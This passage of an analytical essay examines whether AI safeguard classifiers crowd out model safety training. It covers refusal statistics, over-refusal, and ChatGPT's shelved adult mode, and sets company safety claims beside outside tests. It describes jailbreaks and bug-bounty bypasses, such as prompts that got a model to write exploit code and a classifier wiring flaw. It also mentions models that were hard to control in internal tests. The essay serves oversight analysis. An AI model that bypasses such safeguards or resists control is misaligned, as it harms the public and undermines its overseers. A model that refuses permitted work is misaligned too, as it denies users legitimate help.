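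In the latest model card, Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of highly sensitive biology questions, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5. The test apparently ran without the production safeguards, making this the card's closest measure of refusals by the model alone. The people in the test questions had no bad intentions, so some of the increase may be over-refusal.

### One model with and without its safeguards

Anthropic has sold the same model with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5, and with the relevant ones lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. It did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Testing both forms shows how much the classifiers add, but it can't show whether Anthropic trained the underlying model less carefully because it had classifiers, since both forms have the same training.

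A cybersecurity test that xAI used in two successive model cards shows how much scores with and without safeguards can differ. The test requires a model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. In July 2026, xAI gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0% because it had refused every task. In August, xAI gave it 78.1%, using a figure from Anthropic's own tests without safeguards. The two scores are not evidence that the model changed. The score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also rose between the cards, from 73.7% to 81.8%.

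Outsiders usually see only the guarded version of a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes test results that mixed two models because Fable 5's safeguards had diverted some tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. On one test of agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on diverted tasks. The same mixing affects safety tests. Anthropic explains that when Fable's biology classifier fires, the request now goes to Opus 5, so whether the user gets a harmful answer depends partly on how well Anthropic trained Opus 5. xAI made a point of never falling back to another model.

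Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 is more helpful for comparing models over time. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 responded to prompts about prohibited uses about as well as earlier models did, and raised concerns about a user's ultimate goal sooner than Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is somewhat reassuring, but Sonnet 4.6 also came out after Anthropic had developed its classifiers, so comparing the two can't show whether its models became less safe after that point.

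OpenAI's figures suggest that its safety training has become stronger. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of the company's cybersecurity jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards at every launch since February 2026. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also reported that the model handled unsafe requests better and made fewer needless refusals. The pattern goes back at least to GPT-5, when OpenAI introduced a new method of safety training and also decided to treat the reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, a classification that calls for stronger safeguards.

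These cases show that a company can improve both layers at once, though this may be easier for large companies with money to spare than for small ones. We can't tell from these cases how much safety training the companies would have done without classifiers.

When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer without a filter. The developer can release a classifier alongside it, as OpenAI did with its downloadable models, but can't make anyone use it. A test of the model alone therefore describes what many people will use. If crowding out were strong, companies would likely train their open-weight models to refuse more reliably than the hosted models they can filter. The comparison would need models of similar ability, since a weaker model sometimes fails to give a harmful answer because it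 doesn't know one.

### What a before-and-after comparison needs

A single weak score for the model alone could have several causes. The model may always have been weak, as Claude was against jailbreaks in 2025, the test may have become harder, or the developer may have deliberately loosened refusals because customers complained. To show weakening, a researcher needs at least two measurements of the model alone, from before and after the developer had a classifier it could rely on. The dividing line between before and after is probably when the training team learned that a good classifier was coming, which could be months before the public heard of it.

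Both measurements must use the same test under the same conditions. Grok 4.1, for example, appeared to become less safe when the test languages changed. The system prompt matters too, because a company can make up for weaker training by adding instructions, and a tester who leaves them in won't notice that the training is weaker.

Jailbreaks make this harder, because a fixed set becomes less informative as developers train against it, and results on a new set aren't comparable with results on the old one. Developers can solve this by running both the old and new models on both sets. xAI describes its jailbreak collection as continuously updated, yet its July and August cards both report 0.73% for Grok 4.5, which the August card compares with 0.04% for Grok 4.6. Unless the collection did not change between the cards, the two models faced different attacks. On an older public set of jailbreaks,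 Grok 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, with 3.9% against 1.5%. OpenAI (2026) handled a similar problem better. When it updated some of its alignment tests in September, it kept Astra's original results in the system card and added the results on the new versions in an appendix.

The scores also have to be precise enough to show a change. xAI rounded its 2025 scores to whole percentages, so a model could have gone from answering 0.1% of harmful requests to answering 0.4%, a fourfold increase, and still scored 0%.

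Hard, independent tests leave far more room to detect a change in a model's refusals than tests on which it already scores 100%. Grok 4.6 refused 100% of dangerous biology requests in xAI's own set. The biology company LatchBio tested it on 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard, and it refused 59.2%. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) presents this as the best balance of any model tested, because Grok also completed 64.8% of routine tasks and no other system exceeded 50% on both.

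A drop in refusals of harmful requests is stronger evidence of neglected safety training if the model still refuses just as many harmless ones (over-refusal), because it has then become worse at telling the two apart. If it also refuses fewer harmless requests, its developer may have moved the threshold for refusing without training it any less.

Models also vary for reasons unrelated to guardrails. The results of the Grok audit went from 19% to 33% to 14% in about eight months. With swings that large, comparing one release before a classifier was added with one after it proves very little, and several releases on each side would be much better. It would also help to compare subjects the classifier covers with ones it doesn't. If refusals weaken for chemistry, which has a filter, but hold up for fraud, which has none, crowding out becomes a more plausible explanation. A comparison closer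 to the ideal would require access to the company's internal decisions, such as how much computation it planned to spend on safety training.

No company publishes all of this, but companies can give outsiders access to models without the usual safeguards. xAI gave independent evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 for cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's trusted partners already use a version of its model with safeguards lifted.

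### The case for putting safety outside the model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property* that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". They would therefore question treating a model that is less safe on its own as a bad sign, as this section has so far.

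Their main argument is that a model lacks the information it would need to judge whether its output will be used for harm. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email that lures people to a malicious website. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm is in the website, which the model never sees. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any email like this, even for marketing departments.

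Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, they argue, and the difficult parts of making a weapon are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions a would-be terrorist would ask are ordinary bioengineering questions, and refusing them all would stop much legitimate work. Someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content did about 50 times more than false content to increase vaccine hesitancy on social media.

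They conclude from this that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They also favour monitoring accounts for misuse after the fact. An analyst who can see hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model judging a single request, and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some people.

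In their view, relying on the model would let through misuse that looks innocent and block innocent requests that look like misuse. Moving the decision outside the model should therefore reduce over-refusal, and any measure of the offset ought to include that benefit. xAI considers refusing legitimate biological work as dangerous as helping a malicious user, since doctors and disease-monitoring programmes also rely on these models.

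Separate safeguards also let a developer set different restrictions for different customers. Anthropic can lift Mythos 5's classifiers for a company that defends hospitals from hackers. If it had trained the model itself to refuse such work, it would need to train another model for that company. A developer that sells the same model with and without classifiers therefore has a reason to train fewer refusals into it, though this doesn't show that Anthropic did so.

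Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and want models trained to refuse it. They also see some use in testing and training models.

The essay's argument supports classifiers less than it first seems to. A classifier that reads one prompt and one answer has no more information about the malicious website than the model does. Running outside the model gives it a separate judgement, a threshold the developer can adjust and resistance to some jailbreaks, but doesn't automatically give it more context. It gains context if it can look across a whole conversation or account. The essay ends by warning that no amount of "guardrails" will make up for the lack of a legal way to hold developers to the costs of misuse. The essay alone would not justify a company's decision to cut safety training because it had a prompt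 filter.

The 2024 biology example may hold less well now. It rests on the claim that models mostly repeat available information while the practical steps remain hard. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 scored 65.5% and 67.4% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, for which xAI's earlier cards put the human expert baseline at about 22%. That test covers the kind of practical help the essay regarded as missing. A model that can give this help makes misuse more serious, but the context problem remains because a legitimate virologist needs the same help.

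### When the filter isn't there

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2024, accepted much of the essay but objected to any blanket rule, arguing that some safeguards make sense inside the model and others around it, and that the choice should be made carefully in each case. The practical reason to keep some inside is that a filter protects people only while it is running.

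The filter may not run everywhere. In August 2025 xAI described its biology and chemistry filters as covering all its product surfaces, meaning the apps and services through which people reach the model. A year later it wrote that Grok 4.6 has filters on "some deployment surfaces". Customers can reach Grok 4.6 through xAI's programming interface, the Cursor code editor, Microsoft Office add-ins and several outside companies. Wherever the filter is absent, the only safeguards are safety training and the system prompt.

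A running filter can also fail because of an ordinary mistake. During Anthropic's bug bounty, one report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in how the company had connected the output classifier. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

For ordinary harmful requests, the model's training makes a large difference. Grok 4.1's figures illustrate this, if we assume that a model with no safety training would answer everything. With a filter that misses 3% of harmful requests, the trained model would answer about 2 out of 1,000 and the untrained model 30. If the filter went down, they would answer 70 and 1,000. Under prompt injection, the filter misses 20%, so the untrained model would give 200 harmful answers even with the filter. The trained model would give about 90 with no filter, counting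 the extra requests it answers under a jailbreak. The figures come from different test sets, so they show only how the layers interact, but on these numbers replacing training with the filter would leave the public worse off whenever attackers targeted the filter.

The case for safety training is weaker against skilled attackers. In Anthropic's bounty data, losing both classifiers would raise the share of attacks that succeed from 0.5% to 14% with safety training and to about 16% without it, so most of the protection would be lost either way.

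A leak of the weights is the most serious version of the same failure. A thief who stole Fable 5's weights would have the model without its classifiers, which run separately on Anthropic's computers. The stolen copy would keep its safety training and would still refuse a casual user's dangerous requests. But someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so safety training would delay a capable group more than stop it. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data should be harder to reverse than training the model to refuse, although Sharma and colleagues considered it less flexible than a classifier that a developer can update.

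How much harm crowding out would do therefore depends on how the developer offers its model. Moving effort from refusal training to classifiers may do little harm if the company hosts its model, filters every route to it and faces mostly expert attackers. The same shift is much riskier if the company leaves some routes unfiltered or publishes the model's weights, because the model's own refusals are then often the only safeguard against harmful requests.

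## Case reports: release decisions that rest on a safeguard

Companies sometimes say publicly that a safeguard allows them to loosen a restriction or release a stronger model. These statements are the most direct evidence of risk compensation in AI, because the company itself connects the safeguard to the extra risk. OpenAI made such a statement about ChatGPT in October 2025 and gave up part of the plan five months later.

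### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI had made ChatGPT more restrictive out of concern for users with mental health problems. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had mitigated the serious issues and had "new tools", so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Axios, in *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, reported that he promised to let users give ChatGPT a more human personality or have it act like a friend within weeks, and to allow erotica for "verified adults" around December.

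The first change depended on ChatGPT handling people in distress better. The second depended on telling adults from minors, and OpenAI announced that change before it could do so reliably. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) had set out a plan in September, and Fortune (2025) reported a few days after Altman's post that the company was still building the system.

OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, when its owner is active and the age the owner gave. If the system isn't confident, the user gets the under-18 version. Adults placed there by mistake can prove their age with a selfie. A Reuters report carried by ARY News, *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), linked the rollout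 to the company's preparations for adult content.

OpenAI's post gave no error rate. It explained how to correct the mistake when the system classes an adult as a minor. For erotica, classing a minor as an adult matters more, and a teenager has little reason to report that mistake.

The best available figure for how often OpenAI's system classed minors as adults comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which found a rate of about 12% at one point, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives the same figure and says it applied "at times". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives about 10%, but as the share of all users the system might misclassify, which would include adults taken for minors.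 OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so 12% would be 12 million. Fewer than that would have seen erotica, since many wouldn't have asked for it. The 12% figure also comes from an unfinished system that might have improved before launch.

In January OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight researchers and other experts. The council unanimously opposed the plan, which OpenAI had already told them it intended to carry out. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to get access. One adviser, citing users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

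OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and The Next Web reported that engineers found it harder than expected to get the models to produce it reliably. Models trained on sexual material also wrote about illegal acts such as incest, and the engineers struggled to filter that out. So adult mode would have changed the model as well as the rules around it. Age prediction screens users instead of messages, but it would have served as an external guardrail, and OpenAI was prepared to undo some of its safety training while relying on it. Of all the public cases, this comes closest to an open plan to replace training with an outside check.

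The launch of ChatGPT's adult mode slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed it again to work on higher priorities, and later that month put it on hold indefinitely. The company told the *Financial Times* that it first wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. According to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors thought the risk to the company's reputation outweighed the likely profit. In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that adult mode still had no launch date.

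### What a 12% miss rate would have meant

ChatGPT's old rule refused erotica to everyone, so it protected minors without OpenAI having to identify them. Whether an age check could replace that rule depends on how often teenagers were already getting around the refusals, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. The table uses three invented values for that rate and assumes that adult mode would answer every request for erotica from accounts classed as adults and none from accounts classed as minors.

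| Teenagers' requests for erotica answered under the old rule | With the age check added and the old rule kept | With the age check and adult mode | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 12% | 259% |
| 12% | 1.4% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 12% | 55% |

The change leaves minors worse off unless the old refusals were already failing more than 12% of the time. The same condition applies when a classifier replaces safety training. The calculation leaves out the benefit to adults, which was the purpose of the plan, and any harm to adults from emotional dependence, which age prediction does not address.

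The assumption that minors classed correctly get no erotica may be too generous. Since August 2026 OpenAI has placed users it believes to be under 18 in a separate version (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested that version and called it "unsafe". Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI programmes, said it didn't act very differently from the previous one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). The tests covered things like alerting parents and discouraging the chatbot from posing as a friend, so they aren't evidence about erotica. They are still relevant because the protection an age check gives depends on the version of the product it sends children to.

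The error rate was one of several things that stopped adult mode. Staff, advisers and investors also objected, training ran into trouble, and the company had other priorities. No published account identifies which factor was decisive. The case is good evidence that a company will announce an offset before it knows how well the safeguard works. It is weaker evidence that a poor error rate will stop the company, because OpenAI defended the system when the *Journal* published the figure and had been ready to proceed over its advisers' objections.

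The decision also covered only half of the October announcement. The other half, the looser personality, relied on the "new tools" for mental health, and the accuracy of age prediction is not evidence of how well those tools work.

### Safeguards as a condition of release

The leading developers have written policies that allow a model's release if certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, it needed a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level.

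Level 2 relied on training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Level 3 was meant to withstand more capable attackers, and Anthropic built the input and output classifiers to reach it. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed the threshold once the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need stronger ones.

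Anthropic first used the Level 3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that the model needed them. This is the reverse of the order in the adult-mode case. Anthropic said at the time that applying the protections early let it develop and test them before it had to depend on them, and that it might relax them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both define levels of dangerous capability and tie stronger safeguards to them. OpenAI applied its framework in September 2026, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It still planned a broad release but would at first limit the most powerful cyber abilities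 to trusted testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

These frameworks are risk compensation by design. A company that follows one will release a more dangerous model because it has a better safeguard, and will say so. But Anthropic also credits its policy with forcing it to build the classifiers, since it couldn't launch new models without them. If that's right, there is no realistic baseline for measuring how much of the safeguard's benefit the riskier release cancels, because the company might never have built the safeguard without the prospect of a release.

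A conditional release nearly always adds some risk compared with no release, because no classifier catches everything. It can still be defensible if the benefits to users are worth the remaining risk, or if another company is about to release something similar without safeguards. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as its Mythos line within 6 to 12 months. The argument that competitors will soon release similar models deserves some suspicion, because every developer can make it about every other one. It's stronger when the company names the rival model and the date than when it points to rivals in general.

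The safeguard also has to cover the danger that the new capability creates. Anthropic's Level 3 classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company didn't design them to stop jailbreaks that extract a single fact, or to prevent other kinds of misuse. By June 2026 Anthropic had added classifiers for cybersecurity.

### From approved partners to the general public

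Those newer classifiers supported a much larger step. In April 2026 Anthropic had decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large jump in capability. Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted the company as saying wider use would have to wait for safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access for defensive security work, and on 2 June it extended access to roughly 150 more, which had to meet its security requirements.

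The same announcement said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, and that Anthropic had not developed them and knew of no other developer that had. A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, the guarded version of Mythos 5, and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguard sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

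The two statements may be consistent, because the June announcement asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise, while Fable 5 launched with strong but imprecise ones. Anthropic said it had set a much wider safety margin than in any earlier launch, knowing this would block many harmless requests. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also moved staff from other teams in the month before launch, doubling the number of people working on the problem. Still, an outsider reading both statements couldn't have told what had changed in seven days.

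With Mythos Preview, people at Anthropic decided which organisations could use the model. With Fable 5, anyone could use it, and a classifier judged each request. Anthropic published a good deal about what the classifier missed:

- Outsiders found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one during a brief first look.
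- Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks that an outside partner tried, even when the partner added one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.
- The classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test.

None of these amounts to a false negative rate against skilled attackers working on a real target. The one serious public test came three days after launch. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it placed export controls on both models. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, and because Anthropic couldn't quickly check its users' nationality, it suspended access for everyone.

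Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration, so the bypass hadn't released any ability unique to Mythos. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more ordinary coding. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The US government's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

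The episode supports the release in one respect, because Anthropic could withdraw the model within a day and repair the classifier. It could have done neither if it had published the model's weights. But outsiders found a limited flaw in the safeguard within days of the release decision that depended on it.

The wide margin lasted only until September, when some users of Fable 5.1 could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, in addition to the earlier cut for biology. Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), connected the change to complaints from developers. Either a more accurate classifier or a lower standard would reduce interventions. It is hard to tell which happened from the number of interventions alone, but it would be easy if the company published false negative rates from the same attacks before and after the change.

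### When a person used to approve each step

Coding agents raise the same issue on a smaller scale. They may need to run commands, delete files or send data over the internet, and the cautious approach is to ask the user before each risky step. Some products now let an automated check approve routine steps and ask the user only about doubtful ones. Unlike Anthropic's vetting of partners, this replaces a human check that many people do badly, because they may approve the hundredth request of the day without reading it.

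How much this matters depends on the person. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and 10 of them would do harm. A user who approves almost everything stops 1 of the 10, so 9 happen. An automated check that misses 20% of harmful actions lets 2 through. If the user then feels safe enough to give the agent three times as much work, 6 harmful actions happen. The extra work offsets 57% of the check's benefit, but the user is still better off than with 9.

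A careful user would have stopped 8 of the 10 harmful actions personally, so 2 happen with or without the switch to automatic approval. If this user also triples the agent's workload, 6 harmful actions happen. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer's miss rate isn't enough to determine whether automatic approval is safe. The developer would also need to know how many harmful actions users had been catching and how much more work they handed over once the approval prompts stopped.

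Developers have an obvious reason to remove the prompts, since people get more done without them. The product is meant to increase use, so use can rise without anyone becoming reckless. Automatic approval is therefore a promising place to look for an offset, since companies can count both the actions that agents take and the ones that users reject.

### Loosening without a new safeguard

Companies also relax their standards when no safeguard has improved. In March 2026 the Axios article *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* blamed the race between developers for this. Its main example was Anthropic, which had just rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, the company would delay a potentially catastrophic model as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic therefore has no commitment to wait if it believes a rival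 is level with it. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives".

Anthropic gave a different account in February. It said the thresholds had been hard to apply, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but this did not prove they were dangerous. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards its higher levels required. As an example, it cited a report from the research organisation RAND that described the strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

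Both accounts mention competition, but neither mentions a new guardrail. If anything, the missing safeguards explain the change. Under the original policy, a company that couldn't build the required protection couldn't release the model. Anthropic changed the requirement because it doubted that anyone could build the protections alone. A company's own written conditions therefore restrain it less than they seem to, because it can revise them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it.

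Anthropic switched on its Level 3 classifiers in May 2025 and loosened its policy nine months later. That sequence is consistent with risk compensation but doesn't establish it. The classifiers may have played some part, since a company whose first safeguards worked might worry less about the next ones. But Anthropic's explanation doesn't support that reading, and testing it would require comparing Anthropic with companies that had no classifiers.

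### Models that companies are holding back

In 2024 Trammell and his critic agreed that developers were showing little restraint for a safeguard to relax. By late 2026 there was more.

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities, and it paused some other model work. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in the same week, said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic cited safeguards as its reason for not slowing down, but this is a weaker case than adult mode because the company was defending its existing pace.

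That report also described an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quoted the company as having no current plans to release it. Employees were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data, and Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. If a company keeps a model internal for ordinary business reasons rather than for safety, a better classifier wouldn't lead it to release the model.

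The strongest report of restraint came in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. These are employees' views, and the companies may decide otherwise. But if the companies hold the models back, Trammell's restraint condition is met, and a safeguard that seemed good enough could lead them to release a great deal of capability at once.

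Which safeguard could loosen this kind of restraint depends on what the employees fear. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons addresses misuse by customers, but some of the concern in Mills's report was that the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, which the classifier would not fix. Tools that monitor a model and stop it when it exceeds its instructions are more likely to have this effect. They would also matter for models that are never released to the public, since the companies use those too.

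OpenAI's release of Astra is limited evidence of risk compensation. In August OpenAI wasn't sure whether the model had critical cyber abilities. About two weeks later it had concluded that the model did, and announced a broad release anyway. Since its estimate of the danger had gone up, something else must have made the release acceptable, most likely the new safety practices and the limits on access. That would make this a case of risk compensation. But there are other possible explanations. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on the day of OpenAI's announcement, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI may have planned from the start to wait only a few weeks.

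Nobody can rerun that August with the same model and rivals but no new safeguards. More cases would help only partly, because the public hears about them selectively. Companies announce releases and explain them in terms of safety, while a model that a team quietly delayed because its classifier was too weak may never appear in any report. The adult-mode figures became public only because people told reporters about them. A collection of such cases will contain many releases that companies justified by citing safeguards, whether or not the safeguards led to the releases.

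## What companies promise about guardrails, and who answers when they fail

The advisers who opposed OpenAI's adult mode could raise their doubts with the company, but most customers know only what a company says publicly about its safeguards. If it promises too much, customers may take risks they would otherwise avoid, even if the company has been as careful as ever.

A company can promise too much about a safeguard without saying anything false. For example, it may quote a score from an easy test, or call the safeguard "robust" without naming the attacks it resisted.

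### Claims set beside tests

In August 2025 xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests, even under jailbreaks. Microsoft also sold access to the model through its cloud service, Azure. It told customers in the model's catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), that it had found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way. It warned that Grok 4 carried a higher risk of harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

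Both companies may have been right. xAI got its 0% figure with its refusal policy in the system prompt, and Microsoft may have tested the model without that policy. The companies also used different tests. But a customer who had seen only xAI's figure would have had little reason to expect Microsoft's warning.

The table pairs each of four claims, including this one, with a test of the same safeguard or an earlier version. OpenAI's statement comes from its reply to a group of lawsuits, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

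| Date of claim | Claim | Test | Why the two can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | xAI: Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests | Microsoft: lower safety and jailbreak scores than other models | Different tests, and possibly different system prompts |
| April 2026 | xAI: its filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge | xAI, five months earlier: the filter missed 3% of biology requests, and 20% under prompt injection | The claim covers only direct requests, and xAI may have improved the filter |
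| June 2026 | Anthropic: Fable 5's safeguards are "robust enough for a general release" | Amazon researchers, within days: prompts that got Fable 5 to find software flaws and exploit one | "Robust enough" sets no acceptable miss rate |
| October 2026 | OpenAI: "industry-leading" protections for young users | Common Sense Media: ChatGPT for Teens is "unsafe" | The best protection in an industry can still be poor |

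None of these tests proves a claim false, because three of the four claims are too vague for any single test to refute and the one precise number depends on the conditions of xAI's test. Published defences have often failed under determined testing, so a claim that doesn't specify the attackers probably overstates the protection against skilled attackers.

Four pairs are too few to show how often companies overclaim, especially since a pair can exist only where someone has published a test. Some claims also come with unflattering evidence, as xAI's claim about Grok 4.6 and biology did.

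### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

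The suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, so the company's public statements matter as much as the chatbot's behaviour. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan) uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the legal theories. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its App Store age ratings. It also alleges that OpenAI hid design features that make users dependent, tested the product inadequately, and failed to secure the environments in which it tests AI agents.

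A central claim in Arkansas's suit against OpenAI is that the company knew of serious risks and still sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers, according to Stan (2026), *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. Florida had made a similar accusation in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while suppressing internal safety warnings.

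Guardrails are only a small part of the alleged deception. Bernard and Hendrix list several things the states regard as a façade of safety, including OpenAI's non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age rating of its app. The states also point out in their complaints that some guardrails are easy to get around.

OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It mentioned parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. According to OpenAI figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and the average teenager spends under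 15 minutes a day on it.

OpenAI's reply doesn't address the central charge in the suits, that in earlier years the company promised more than it knew to be true. Good protections today wouldn't settle that question, and OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens only in August 2026. Average use could also be low even if a small number of teenagers spend hours a day with the chatbot, and the states are most worried about those users. The admission that no system is perfect would help OpenAI more if it had been just as prominent when parents were deciding whether to let their children use the product.

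The states have yet to prove their allegations. They share the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits don't amount to eight independent investigations. Zweifel-Keegan describes a limited, shared pool of evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblower accounts. California followed with its own suit on 16 November. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that it also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

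A trial might produce findings about what OpenAI knew, but these cases may settle first. In August, Meta ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media with an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims from nearly every state. A similar deal with OpenAI could improve its safeguards without establishing whether the company deceived anyone.

### Cases that regulators have closed

In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, settled a case about a classifier's accuracy with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing put the accuracy at 53% on general-purpose text, because the model had learned to classify only academic writing well. The FTC called the claim false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and its order bars Workado from making such claims without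 reliable evidence.

This reasoning applies easily to guardrails. An accuracy figure describes a classifier's performance on one kind of text, and customers may use the classifier on another. A safety filter that blocks 98% of plainly worded harmful requests could do far worse on disguised ones, and a company that advertised the 98% without saying it covers only plainly worded requests would risk the same charge.

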